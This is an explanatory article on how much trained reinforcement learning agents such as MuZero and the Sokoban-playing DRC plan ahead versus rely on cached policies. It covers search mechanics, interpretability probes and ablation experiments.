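# How much trained deep reinforcement learning agents plan, and how much they rely on cached policies

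## Cached policies, planning and how to tell them apart

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the agent's actions, and training adjusts the network's weights so that those actions earn more reward. A trained agent can either use a response already stored in its weights or work out where each option would lead before choosing. The two may look identical from the outside, because an observer sees only the resulting action.

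Researchers have closely studied the balance between planning and cached policies in two kinds of agent, MuZero and the DRC. MuZero, a DeepMind system, searches through predicted futures before it moves. The DRC is a recurrent network (one that carries an internal state from step to step) that plays the puzzle game Sokoban without a separate search algorithm.

### Rewards, returns and a box-pushing game

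Sokoban takes place on a small grid with walls, boxes and target squares, and the agent wins by getting every box onto a target. At each step it moves up, down, left or right, or stays where it is. Moving into a box pushes it one square in the same direction, unless a wall or another box is in the way, in which case nothing moves. The game is hard because the agent can't pull boxes. A box pushed into a corner stays there, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), an analysis of a Sokoban-playing network, notes that Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory.

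The game gives the field's basic terms something to refer to. A *state* is the situation the agent faces, here the layout of the board. An *action* is one of its five choices. A *reward* is a number that the agent receives after each action. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained a DRC agent on boards with four boxes. It received +1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, +10 for finishing the level and −0.01 for every step. The *return* is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less:

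Gₜ = Rₜ + γRₜ₊₁ + γ²Rₜ₊₂ + γ³Rₜ₊₃ + …

Here Rₜ is the reward at step t, and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. Bush and colleagues set γ to 0.97, so a bonus of 10 twenty steps ahead adds 10 × 0.97²⁰, or about 5.4, to the current return.

The action with the highest immediate reward can lower an agent's return. Bush and colleagues designed "Cutoff" levels in which one box stands next to a target at the mouth of a corridor, while another box and target lie at the far end. Pushing the near box onto its target earns +1 immediately but blocks the corridor, so the agent can't reach the far box and misses a later reward of +10. An agent that maximises its next reward makes this push, whereas one that maximises its return moves the box out of the way and enters the corridor.

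A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. The *value function* V(s) is the average return the agent would get from state s by following its policy. The *action value* Q(s, a) is the average return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. In a Cutoff level, the tempting push has a high reward but a low Q. Both V and Q depend on the policy, so the same position may be worth much more to a strong player than to a weak one. The agent has to estimate both values because the board doesn't show them.

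### Knowing the way and reading the map

A commuter who has driven to the same office for years turns left at the church without thinking about where the turn leads. That habit is a cached policy. The commuter also knows that the office is about 25 minutes from the church, without adding up the stretches of road in between, and that figure is a cached value. A visitor with a map has neither, and plans by tracing a few routes, adding up the distances and taking the shortest.

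Following a habitual route is faster than planning one on a map, but the map is useful when a bridge closes. A driver who marks the closure on the map can find a new route with the same procedure, while a driver following habit still ends up at the river. Errors in the map can also send a driver the wrong way, and they have more chances to matter on a longer route. Drivers can combine the two methods by tracing the first few junctions on the map and relying on memory for how long the rest will take. Similarly, tree search in agents like MuZero looks some moves ahead and uses a cached value for whatever lies beyond.

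A neural network caches a policy in its weights rather than as a memorised list of boards. The weights encode a function that takes any board and produces action probabilities and a value estimate. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained both outputs together in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, which introduced the DRC. Their algorithm compares the return that followed an action with the network's earlier value estimate. The action becomes more likely if the return was higher and less likely if it was lower, and the value estimate moves towards the return.

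A cached policy also produces actions for boards the agent has never seen, so success on a new level does not by itself show that the agent plans. After a billion steps of training, the DRC that Guez and colleagues tested solved 99% of unseen Sokoban levels of ordinary difficulty. A plain convolutional network without recurrence solved 92%. The plain network may also look ahead somewhere in its layers, but its score doesn't show whether it does.

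### Planning in training and planning before a move

*On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hamrick, Friesen et al., 2020) defines planning as using a model of the world to construct imagined trajectories. A model here is anything that predicts the next state and reward from the current state and an action. Programmers can supply the model, as with the rules of chess, or the agent can learn it.

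Decision-time planning uses the model to choose the next action. A classic example is model-predictive control, which optimises a sequence of actions starting from the present state. Background planning uses the model during training to improve the policy or value function. The classic example is Dyna, which trains the policy on experience simulated by the model. In the commuter's terms, background planning is memorising the route from a map at home, then travelling without consulting the map.

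According to Hamrick and colleagues, decision-time methods often adapt quickly to new circumstances but may perform poorly when rewards are rare or the agent has to reason far ahead. Background methods often need less real experience than model-free methods, but after training they leave the agent with a cached policy, which can be brittle in situations unlike those it learned from. Many systems combine both kinds. MuZero, for example, uses search both to choose moves and to produce the targets its network learns from.

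With so much overlap, asking whether an agent "plans" can mean any of three things:

- Did planning take part in the agent's training?
- Does an added planner run when the trained agent acts?
- Does the network plan inside its own computation?

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. For example, a MuZero agent trained with search but run without it has a policy shaped by planning, perhaps decisively, but uses no added planner when it acts. A DRC agent, by contrast, is trained model-free, without an explicit model of the world, and has no planner added afterwards. If it plans at all, it does so within the network.

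That last possibility makes "cached" an imprecise term. A network's direct output counts as its cached policy because the agent produces it without a separate search, but the network may still look ahead while computing that output. A deep network, or a recurrent one that runs several rounds per move, can perform enough steps in sequence to make this possible.

### Testing a trained agent

The training code shows whether planning took part in training. Finding out what happens when the agent acts takes experiments.

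If an agent uses search, an experimenter can freeze its weights and change only the search. Hamrick and colleagues made trained MuZero agents act directly from the policy prior, the cached policy that also guides the search. They then let the agents search with up to 625 simulations per move, each of which extends the tree of imagined futures by one step. The difference in score measures how much search adds when the agent acts, for that task and search budget.

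Removing search from a trained agent does not measure how much search contributed during training, because that contribution is already in the weights. Search may therefore have been essential during training even if removing it afterwards makes little difference. Testing this requires training new agents with less search, which Hamrick and colleagues also did. Removing search also does not measure any planning inside the network, which continues as before.

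A score can fall as the search grows even when looking ahead could help on the task. The learned model may pile up errors over long imagined paths, or the cached values at the ends of those paths may be wrong. Hamrick and colleagues separated these causes by replacing the learned model with the real game simulator. If extra search still lowers the score with the simulator, the likely cause is the value function or the policy prior.

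The DRC has no search budget to vary, but experimenters can give it extra time to compute before it acts. Guez and colleagues made trained agents do nothing for up to ten steps at the start of a level while the network kept processing the same board. Performance on medium-difficulty levels rose by about 5% (*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* reports 4.7%). A fully connected LSTM, which is a simpler recurrent network, showed no such improvement. The network receives no new information during these steps, so the gain must come from the extra computation.

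It is harder to say what that computation consists of. A network built from small local filters may need several rounds to carry information across the board, so extra rounds could improve a heuristic without the network comparing possible futures. The lack of a large gain doesn't rule out planning either, since a network that finishes its plan in the usual time would benefit little from more. Bush and colleagues examined a single-layer DRC variant that solved only 0.8% more medium-difficulty levels after five thinking steps. They could still read planning-related information from its activations and steer the agent by altering them.

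The most direct way to test whether an agent plans is to read and alter its internal state. Researchers read it with probes, which are simple classifiers that take a network's activations as input. Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for each square of the board, whether the agent would later push a box off that square and in which direction. They got the correct answers by letting the agent play its levels to the end.

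A probe on the network's activations might succeed by computing the answer from the board layout, so a second probe of the same kind was trained on the raw board for comparison. If the probe on the activations does much better, the network has computed something about its own future behaviour that is not plain from the board.

However, a network can contain information that doesn't affect its behaviour. To test for an effect, Bush and colleagues added a vector learned by a probe, such as the one for "no box will leave this square", to the activations at chosen squares. They then checked whether the agent took the different route that the edit implied, using random vectors of similar size as a control. If the agent follows the edited plan far more often than it does with the random vectors, the representation helps cause its behaviour.

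This method finds only what the experimenter thought to look for. Bush and colleagues also tested whether the network stores its plan as a list of upcoming actions, up to ten steps ahead. They rejected the idea because probes for that list did little better than probes on the raw board. If they had tested only that idea, they would have missed the square-by-square plan. A successful intervention also doesn't show where the plan came from. A network that recalled a whole route from similar boards and then followed it could pass both the reading and the altering tests. Ruling that out requires watching how the plan develops from one round of computation to the next.

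### Two definitions of planning

Which of these tests matters most depends on how planning is defined, and the two main Sokoban studies disagree about that. Guez and colleagues questioned whether the definition should depend on an agent's inner workings at all. They imagined a deep network trained to imitate a planner almost perfectly, and asked why this should not count as planning.

Their own approach, which they called behaviourist, was to look for three properties. A planning agent should generalise relatively easily, because it can compute an answer for its current position, whereas a simple learned function struggles to cover every possible position. It should learn from relatively little data, since the rules of a game are often easier to learn than the value of each position. And it should make good use of extra thinking time, especially where mistakes are irreversible.

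Bush and colleagues define planning by its mechanism. An agent plans if it forms plans (sequences of possible future actions), evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. The definition doesn't require an explicit world model, since the agent can predict consequences in any way. It deliberately excludes background planning and covers only decision-time planning.

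The imagined imitator plans under the behavioural definition if it generalises, learns efficiently and improves with time, but under the mechanistic definition only if it imitates by forming and evaluating plans inside the network. Bush and colleagues object to the behavioural definition, arguing that complicated learned heuristics could produce planning-like behaviour in the environments studied. The objection is a good one, particularly against treating generalisation and data efficiency as signs of planning, because both come in degrees and a good heuristic can have them too.

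The mechanistic definition is hard to apply in practice. Probes and interventions can provide evidence about whether an agent forms plans and whether those plans affect its actions, but it is much harder to test whether the agent evaluates them. As evidence of evaluation, Bush and colleagues relied largely on examples in which the decoded route changed after proving blocked or too long, and they describe this evidence as suggestive.

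The choice of definition matters for predicting what an agent will do, because two agents can behave alike on familiar levels and differently on unfamiliar ones. The rule "push the box onto the nearest target" works until the target is at the entrance to a corridor. An agent that predicts the consequences of the push may avoid the mistake, provided that its predictions, which come from the same training, are still accurate on the new board.

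## How MuZero turns search into a cached policy

MuZero's search also produces the training targets for its network, so the network learns to predict the search's moves without searching. If the network learned to do this perfectly, searching would no longer improve its choice of moves.

### One move, step by step

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, introduced MuZero as an agent that plans without knowing the rules of its game. Its network has three parts:

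s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ)

rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ)

The encoder h turns recent observations o into a hidden state s⁰, which is an array of numbers. The observations are the last eight board positions in Go and the last 32 screens in Atari video games. The dynamics function g takes a hidden state and an action a, and predicts the immediate reward r and the next hidden state. The prediction function f computes the policy prior p and the cached value v from any hidden state. The index k counts imagined steps from the present.

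The hidden state only has to hold what g and f need to predict rewards, policies and values. It does not have to resemble the board or contain enough information to reconstruct a position.

To choose a move, MuZero applies h once, and the result becomes the root of a search tree. Each node is a hidden state and each branch is an action. MuZero then runs a fixed number of simulations, 800 per move in board games and 50 in Atari.

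A simulation begins with selection. It starts at the root and follows branches until it reaches an action that no earlier simulation has tried from that node. At every node s on the way, it takes the action with the highest score under the pUCT rule:

score(s, a) = Q(s, a) + P(s, a) · [√N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))] · [c₁ + log((N(s) + c₂ + 1) / c₂)]

Here Q(s, a) is the average return after action a in earlier simulations, and P(s, a) is the action's probability under the policy prior. N(s, a) is the number of visits to the action, and N(s) is the total over all actions at the node. Schrittwieser and colleagues set c₁ to 1.25 and c₂ to 19,652, so the last bracket grows only from 1.25 to about 1.29 over 800 visits.

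The first term favours actions that have turned out well so far. The second favours actions with a high prior and few visits, and it shrinks each time the search visits the action. An untried action with a prior of 0.6 gets thirty times the bonus of one with a prior of 0.02, so a short search may never try the second action. In board games, MuZero adds random noise to the prior at the root during training, so the search may also try moves with a low prior.

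MuZero then expands the tree by applying g once to predict the reward and hidden state that follow the untried action, and f once to the new hidden state. The new node joins the tree with its prior, and its actions start with no visits.

The simulation ends with backup, which updates the value estimates along the path back to the root. For each action on the path, MuZero adds up the discounted rewards that the model predicted from that action on, plus the discounted cached value of the new node. Suppose a simulation in Sokoban consists of two moves with predicted rewards of −0.01 and 1, and f gives the resulting state a value of 5. With a discount factor of 0.97, the estimate for the first move is −0.01 + 0.97 × 1 + 0.97² × 5, or about 5.66. If three earlier simulations had given that move an average of 5, its Q rises to about 5.17. MuZero also rescales Q to lie between 0 and 1 before using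 it in the pUCT rule, so that the same constants work in games with very different scores.

Every simulation therefore ends with a cached value estimate. The search replaces a single estimate for the current position with many estimates for later positions, combined with predicted rewards.

After the simulations finish, each action's share of the visits at the root becomes its probability in the search policy, and MuZero samples its move from that policy. In Atari, it samples in proportion to N(a)^(1/T), where N(a) is the action's visit count and the temperature T falls from 1 to 0.25 during training. If 50 visits are split 30 to 20 between two actions, the first has a probability of 0.6 at T = 1 and about 0.84 at T = 0.25.

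### Training the network on the search

MuZero stores each game it plays, along with the search policy at every move. Training takes a stretch of stored play, encodes its first observation with h, and then applies g to the next K actions that the agent really took. Schrittwieser and colleagues used K = 5. The loss compares the network's predictions at each step with what happened:

lₜ(θ) = Σₖ [ lʳ(uₜ₊ₖ, rₜᵏ) + lᵛ(zₜ₊ₖ, vₜᵏ) + lᵖ(πₜ₊ₖ, pₜᵏ) ] + c‖θ‖², for k = 0, …, K

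The first term compares the predicted reward r with the real reward u. The second compares the cached value v with a target z. In board games, z is the final result. In Atari, z is ten steps of real rewards plus the search's value estimate at the end of them, so search also helps train the cached values. The last term keeps the network's weights θ from growing large.

The third term turns planning into a cached policy. It is the cross-entropy −Σₐ π(a) log p(a) between the search policy π and the network's own policy p, and it is smallest when the two are equal. If a search gave 60% of its visits to one move, training pushes the network towards giving that move a probability of 0.6 before any search. The next search from a similar position then starts from a better prior. It uses fewer simulations on poor moves and produces a new target, which the network is then trained to match.

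A variant called MuZero Reanalyze searches stored positions again with the latest network and uses the new results as policy targets in 80% of training updates. The agent has already moved in those positions, so these searches don't choose moves. They are background planning, done with the same algorithm that MuZero uses for decision-time planning.

### From expert iteration to MuZero

The idea of training a network on the results of a search it guides is older than MuZero. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, called it expert iteration. A slow expert (the tree search) finds good moves, a fast apprentice (the network) learns to imitate them, and the improved apprentice then guides the expert. DeepMind independently developed the same scheme for its Go program AlphaGo Zero. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess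 and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, extended it to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) and called the result AlphaZero. AlphaZero searches with the true rules of the game, which MuZero replaces with a learned model. The same method can train networks for different games, but each network's cached policy is specific to its game. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out, for example, that a network AlphaZero has trained for shogi can't play Go well.

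An experiment by Anthony and colleagues shows one full round of the cycle in the board game Hex. They trained a network to imitate a plain tree search that ran 10,000 simulations per move. Without searching, the network won 87 of 162 games against the search it had imitated. When they used the network to guide the search, it beat the plain search in 97% of games. By comparison, a plain search with twice as many simulations won only 56% of games against the original.

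They also compared training the network to imitate only the move that the search chose with training it to imitate the whole distribution of visits. Both networks predicted the chosen move about equally well, but the one trained on visits was about 50 Elo points stronger (Elo is a rating scale for players). Visit counts show when two moves are nearly as good as each other, so the network can focus on being accurate in positions where a mistake matters more. MuZero also trains its policy to match the distribution of visits.

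### What the visit counts approximate

The pUCT rule looks like a recipe that somebody tuned by hand, and to a large extent it is. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, showed that it nevertheless comes close to solving a well-defined problem. Write π for the policy prior, q for the search's value estimates and y for a candidate policy. The search approximately finds the y that maximises

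q·y − λ KL(π, y)

The first part, q·y = Σₐ q(a)y(a), is the expected value of choosing actions according to y. The second is a penalty for moving away from the prior π. KL(π, y) = Σₐ π(a) log(π(a)/y(a)) is zero when y equals π, and it grows without limit as y(a) approaches zero for any action with positive probability under π. The number λ controls the strength of the penalty.

To see the connection, let y(a) be the share of visits that action a has received, counting one extra visit per action to avoid dividing by zero. If the slowly changing bracket in the pUCT rule is treated as a constant c, the score becomes

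q(a) + λ π(a)/y(a), with λ = c√N / (|A| + N)

where N is the number of simulations so far and |A| is the number of actions. Each visit to an action raises its share y(a) and so lowers its score. The search always visits the action with the highest score, which pulls the scores towards one common value α. Setting q(a) + λπ(a)/y(a) = α and rearranging gives

y(a) = λπ(a) / (α − q(a))

where α is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is also the exact solution of the maximisation problem, as one can check by setting the derivative to zero.

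Since λ shrinks roughly as 1/√N, the search policy stays near the prior when the search is short and depends more on the search's value estimates as it gets longer. Model-free algorithms such as TRPO update their policies in a similar way, weighing higher value against distance from the old policy. Search differs in that it estimates q by looking several steps ahead instead of relying on a single estimate per action.

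Visit counts only roughly approximate the solution when there are few simulations, because the counts from five simulations can't represent a probability of 0.13. Grill and colleagues replaced the counts with the exact solution, y, in the Atari game Ms. Pacman. At five simulations per move, their agent clearly beat standard MuZero, and most of the gain came from training the network on y instead of the counts. From about 24 simulations on, the two agents performed similarly.

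Two later variants, Gumbel AlphaZero and Gumbel MuZero, address the same weakness. According to *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026), ordinary AlphaZero does not guarantee a better policy when the budget is small, and the Gumbel version trains its network on targets built from value estimates instead of visit counts. The target is computed by multiplying each prior probability by exp(q(a)/η), where η corresponds to λ, and rescaling the results to sum to 1.

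### A gain that shrinks

A small example shows what happens when the network repeatedly copies the search. An agent has two actions and a prior of (0.8, 0.2), so it strongly prefers the first. The search finds that the second is better, with q = (0.5, 0.7) on the rescaled range from 0 to 1. Here λ is 0.2, which corresponds to about 35 simulations with two actions and c = 1.25.

The probabilities add up to 1 when α is about 0.789. The solution is then 0.2 × 0.8 / (0.789 − 0.5) ≈ 0.55 for the first action and 0.2 × 0.2 / (0.789 − 0.7) ≈ 0.45 for the second. Running the pUCT rule itself for 35 simulations with these values gives 20 visits to the first action and 15 to the second. The penalty keeps the search from moving all the probability to the better action. A policy of (0.01, 0.99) would have an expected value of 0.698 but a penalty of about 0.64.

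Before the search, the expected value of the policy was 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.54. Afterwards it is 0.589, a gain of 0.049. Now suppose that the network copies the result exactly and the agent searches again, with q and λ unchanged:

| Search | Prior | Search result | Value before | Value after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.80, 0.20) | (0.55, 0.45) | 0.540 | 0.589 | 0.049 |
| 2 | (0.55, 0.45) | (0.33, 0.67) | 0.589 | 0.634 | 0.044 |
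| 3 | (0.33, 0.67) | (0.18, 0.82) | 0.634 | 0.664 | 0.030 |
| 4 | (0.18, 0.82) | (0.10, 0.90) | 0.664 | 0.681 | 0.017 |
| 5 | (0.10, 0.90) | (0.05, 0.95) | 0.681 | 0.690 | 0.009 |
| 6 | (0.05, 0.95) | (0.02, 0.98) | 0.690 | 0.695 | 0.005 |

With these numbers, each search replaces the better action's probability with its square root. The expected value cannot exceed 0.7 here, so the gains from all the searches add up to at most 0.16. The gains therefore tend to zero, as they would under any rule that never lowers the expected value.

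*Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (Oren, Vadocz and colleagues, 2026) defines a broad class of such rules, called greedification operators. Each operator strictly raises the expected value in at least one state, unless the policy already puts all its probability on the actions with the highest q, in which case the same q allows no further gain.

However, the gains can rise before they fall. With a prior of (0.99, 0.01), the first four gains would be 0.018, 0.043, 0.049 and 0.038, because the search at first moves only slightly away from a prior that nearly excludes the better action.

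In this example, search matters greatly in training and very little afterwards. The searches in the six rounds raised the cached policy's value by 0.155, so it now earns 0.695 without any search. Searching once more before the move would add only 0.0025. Hamrick and colleagues also found that search helped the agent more during training than afterwards in most of the environments they tested.

All these gains are measured by q, which is itself an estimate. If the search wrongly rates the second action higher, the network will learn that mistake just as it would learn a real improvement. The penalty for leaving the prior offers some protection by limiting how far one bad search can move the policy. Oren and colleagues refined this protection by making the policy move less on actions whose values are more uncertain. In 9×9 Go, this raised the average strength of Gumbel AlphaZero by about 108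 Elo points after the same amount of training.

### When search keeps its value

The gain vanishes in the example because the network copies each search exactly and because q never changes. Real agents can violate both assumptions.

Copying can fail when the network cannot distinguish two positions that have opposite best actions. For example, q might be (0.5, 0.7) in one and (0.7, 0.5) in the other. The network must give the same policy in both, which is (0.5, 0.5) if they are equally common. The search can distinguish them because it looks ahead, and it moves the policy to about (0.29, 0.71) in the first and (0.71, 0.29) in the second. Training the network to copy both results averages them, which returns its policy to (0.5, 0.5). Search therefore keeps adding about 0.041 to the expected value at every such move, however long training continues.

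An early attempt to imitate tree search in Atari games had a similar problem. Anthony and colleagues report that its network played well below the level of the search, even after learning from 800,000 of the search's moves. They say the speed of expert iteration depends on how far the expert is ahead of the apprentice and how much of that lead the apprentice can learn.

In robot control, for example, joints can move by any amount, so the search samples a few candidate actions and picks the best. The network often represents its policy as a Gaussian, a bell curve with a mean and a spread. *Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* (2026) analyses the effect of training such a network to imitate the best candidate. Training moves the mean towards that action, but also widens the curve if the action lies more than one standard deviation from the mean. The wider curve makes the agent's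 actions noisier, which near an optimum lowers the expected return even if the mean is exactly right.

In the experiments, the spread stayed high throughout training. The proposed fix is to divide each joint's range into bins and have the network assign each bin a probability. Such a network can represent the search's choice exactly, and the remaining error depends on how fine the bins are.

The other assumption, a fixed q, fails whenever a longer search finds something that a shorter one missed. Suppose that training has brought the cached policy to (0.02, 0.98) based on q = (0.5, 0.7), but the second action leads into a trap several moves later and is really worth 0.3. The cached policy is then worth only 0.304. Even if a search with 35 simulations (λ = 0.2) finds the trap, it raises the first action's probability only from 0.02 to 0.14, because the prior probability is so low. The gain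 is 0.024. With about 3,900 simulations, λ falls to 0.02, the probability rises to 0.90 and the gain is 0.176. Search therefore adds more value here than at any point in the original example, even though the network copied its earlier targets almost perfectly.

A proof by Oren and colleagues gives a theoretical reason to expect such gains from looking further ahead. They consider an agent that plans through a limited set of states and uses the value of its current policy wherever a path leaves the set. The agent's best plan is worth at least as much as choosing the best single action and then returning to the current policy. The proof assumes that the model and the values are correct, but a learned model and cached values are only approximate.

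The values also change during training. A better policy leads to better returns, the network learns new values from those returns, and the next search uses the new q. Each round of copying the search into the policy can therefore use up one gain while making another possible. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero played better with search than without it throughout training in both Ms. Pacman and Go. They also found that longer searches helped much more in Go, where the value of a single move can depend on a long, exact sequence of replies.

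## Which uses of search produce MuZero's performance

MuZero uses search in three ways. During training, search produces the policy targets and picks the agent's moves, which determine the positions the network learns from. After training, it picks the agent's moves during evaluation. If full MuZero beats an agent without search, any of these uses could be responsible. In 2020, Hamrick and colleagues separated their effects by training agents that used search in some of these ways but not others.

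### Five agents and eight tasks

Five of the eight tasks are games: Sokoban, Go on a 9×9 board, the Atari games Ms. Pacman and Hero, and Minipacman, a small imitation of Ms. Pacman with a new maze in every game. In the other three, the agent controls a simulated body and has to swing a double pendulum upright and balance it (Acrobot), make a cheetah run (Cheetah) or make a humanoid stand up (Humanoid).

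Hamrick and colleagues first tuned ordinary MuZero for each task. They gave it 10 simulations per move in Minipacman, 25 in Sokoban, 150 in Go and 50 in the other tasks. The resulting agents performed well. For example, they solved 97% of Sokoban levels and won 72% of Go games against Pachi, a program that plays like a strong amateur.

The main experiment compared five variants:

| Variant | Policy targets | Moves in training | Moves in testing | Median score |
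|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-Step | One-step look-ahead | Cached policy | Cached policy | 46.7% |
| Learn | Tree search | Cached policy | Cached policy | 68.5% |
| Data | One-step look-ahead | Tree search | Cached policy | 66.7% |
| Learn+Data | Tree search | Tree search | Cached policy | 90.3% |
| Full MuZero | Tree search | Tree search | Tree search | 100% |

In one-step look-ahead, the agent uses its learned model to predict the reward and next state for an action, then relies on the cached value of that state. Scores are normalised so that a randomly initialised network gets 0% and full MuZero gets 100%. In Acrobot, for example, the random network earned 0.5, Learn+Data 203 and full MuZero 620, so Learn+Data scores (203 − 0.5) / (620 − 0.5), or about 33%.

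Compared with One-Step, search-based targets add 21.8 percentage points to the median and search-based data add 20.0. Using both (Learn+Data) adds 43.6 points, about four fifths of the gap between One-Step and full MuZero. The remaining 9.7 points come from search in testing, since Learn+Data and full MuZero train in the same way and differ only in how they choose moves when tested.

### Better targets and better data

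The scores for individual tasks vary much more than the medians suggest. The last column gives the percentage points that search in testing adds to Learn+Data, with the largest gains first:

| Task | Learn | Data | Learn+Data | Added by search in testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −0.1% | 27.7% | 32.6% | 67.4 |
| 9×9 Go | 48.8% | 34.5% | 55.5% | 44.5 |
| Humanoid | 77.3% | 86.2% | 87.7% | 12.3 |
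| Sokoban | 69.4% | 0.0% | 88.1% | 11.9 |
| Ms. Pacman | 46.0% | 57.7% | 92.5% | 7.5 |
| Cheetah | 88.8% | 75.7% | 94.8% | 5.2 |
| Minipacman | 67.6% | 104.9% | 96.8% | 3.2 |
| Hero | 91.9% | 109.4% | 100.3% | −0.3 |

Search-based targets help more than search-based data in Cheetah, Sokoban and Go, and less in the other five tasks. The difference is largest in Sokoban, where the Data agent used deep search to choose its training moves but still learned to solve almost no levels, because it lacked good targets to learn from.

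The Learn agent learned nothing in Acrobot. Rewards in that task are rare, so an agent that follows a poor cached policy may never find one. The learned model was also part of the problem. When Hamrick and colleagues also trained the model to reconstruct the agent's observations, the Learn agent began to earn rewards. This extra training did not change the overall pattern of results across the five tasks on which they tried it.

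In Hero and Minipacman, the Data agent beat full MuZero, so deep search may have produced worse targets than one-step look-ahead. The Hero result is uncertain because full MuZero's score ranged from about 16,000 to 37,000 across ten training runs, but the runs varied little in Minipacman.

### The tasks that need search in testing

Search at test time usually adds little, but Acrobot and Go are clear exceptions. Without search, the Acrobot score fell from 620 to 203 and the win rate in Go fell from 72% to 40%. In both tasks, the worst run with search beat the best run without it.

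The median doesn't show this. Learn+Data's median of 90.3% is halfway between its scores in Sokoban and Ms. Pacman, and would be the same if the agent had scored zero in both Acrobot and Go. Its mean across the eight tasks is 81.0%, so by the mean, search during testing adds 19 points, about twice the gain measured by the median.

Normalised scores also make the effect of search in Sokoban look small. Search at test time raises the share of solved levels from 85% to 97%, which cuts the failure rate by a factor of five, from 15% to 3%.

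### How much search training needs

Hamrick and colleagues then varied the form of the search during training and judged the agents by their cached policies alone.

They first limited the tree to a depth of one, two, three or five steps, or left it unlimited, while keeping the number of simulations the same. At the depth limit, the search uses the cached value. Depth made little difference in most tasks, and two steps were enough for reasonable performance even in Sokoban and Go. Reward still tended to rise with depth in Go, Sokoban, Acrobot and Ms. Pacman. The rank correlation between depth and reward was 0.96 in Go but −0.88 in Minipacman, where deeper trees made the policy worse. A rank correlation measures how consistently reward rises with depth, not how much, so even in Go most of the benefit could come from the first two steps.

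A shallow search can be enough because training improves the cached values at its edge, which carry information about distant consequences to the root. Deeper trees also rely more on the learned model. In *Muesli*, Hessel, Danihelka and colleagues (2021) found that limiting the depth of a MuZero-style search improved Atari scores when the networks were small. They suggested that small networks may not learn models accurate enough for deep search.

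The next experiment changed how the search chooses actions inside the tree. MuZero normally uses the pUCT rule at every level, but Hamrick and colleagues restricted it to the first one, two, three or six levels and sampled actions from the policy prior below that. When the rule applies only to the first level, the agent compares its immediate options and then simulates following its cached policy. They found that the restriction made no difference except in Go. The evidence for Go is borderline (a correlation of 0.52, with p = 0.06 after correcting for multiple comparisons), though they cite an earlier study of Hex with a similar result.

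The search budget had a much stronger effect. Outside Go, its correlation with reward ranged from 0.61 in Ms. Pacman to 0.88 in Humanoid. In Go, agents did not learn at all with small budgets. However, too many simulations lowered performance in many of the tasks. In Ms. Pacman, two simulations per move gave agents enough signal to learn well.

How much a small search budget affects performance depends partly on how the agent turns search results into training targets. Hamrick and colleagues built their targets from value estimates, but they gave every unvisited action a value of zero and did not tune the method for each task. They expected tuning to improve learning at small budgets. Wu, Guei and colleagues report in *MiniZero* (2023) that the Gumbel variants perform well with as few as two simulations. In their own comparison, more simulations generally produced stronger agents in 9×9 Go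 and Othello, but results varied across 57 Atari games.

Wu and colleagues also varied the number of simulations per move during training. One schedule increased it from two to 200, with the same total as a constant 16 per move. Increasing schedules like this produced much stronger agents in both board games, probably because long searches are wasted early in training, when the cached values at their ends are still poor.

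### A baseline that still looks ahead

One-Step still plans, since it uses a learned model to compare actions, but it looks only one step ahead. Its 46.7% therefore doesn't measure how MuZero would perform with no planning at all, and planning could contribute more than the experiment shows.

Another feature of the baseline works in the opposite direction. Hamrick and colleagues trained One-Step's model to predict one step ahead and the other four variants' models to predict five, so moving from One-Step to Learn or Data changes both the search and the model's training. Muesli, an agent that never looks more than one step ahead, still scored lower on Atari when Hessel and colleagues trained its model to predict one step instead of five. This is apparently because longer predictions help the network learn useful internal representations. The difference in training may therefore explain some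 of the 20 or so points that separate One-Step from Learn and Data.

Like One-Step, Muesli computes its policy targets from one-step predictions and acts directly from its cached policy, but it has a more elaborate update rule. It performed about as well as a MuZero agent with a very similar network. Across 57 Atari games, Muesli's median score was 1,041% of human performance and MuZero's was 1,047%, each with a standard error of 40 points. One-Step's low score therefore reflects its training method as well as its lack of deep search.

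### The order of the additions

At the median, how much each use of search adds barely depends on whether the agent already has the other. Search-based data add 20.0 points to One-Step and 21.8 to Learn, while search-based targets add 21.8 to One-Step and 23.6 to Data.

The order can matter a lot in individual tasks. In Sokoban, adding search-based data to the Learn agent gains 19 points, while adding search-based targets to the Data agent gains 88. In Minipacman, the first change gains 29 points and the second loses 8. Hamrick and colleagues tested whether the two uses interact and found no significant interaction (p = 0.28), but they fitted a single interaction for all eight tasks, so opposite effects in different tasks could have cancelled out.

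The experiment measured the effect of search in testing only on agents that had already used search in both other ways. Three uses that can each be on or off give eight combinations, and the experiment covered five. It doesn't show how much search in testing would add to One-Step, Learn or Data. The gain might be more than 9.7 points, since those agents have learned less from search and so have more left to gain.

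Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *When Search Teaches Style*, ran the kind of crossed experiment that could settle this, but they varied tactical advice instead of search itself. They gave AlphaZero's search rules for spotting urgent moves, and switched the rules on or off separately in training and testing. They counted how often the agent made a necessary defensive move in Gomoku, a game in which players try to get five stones in a row.

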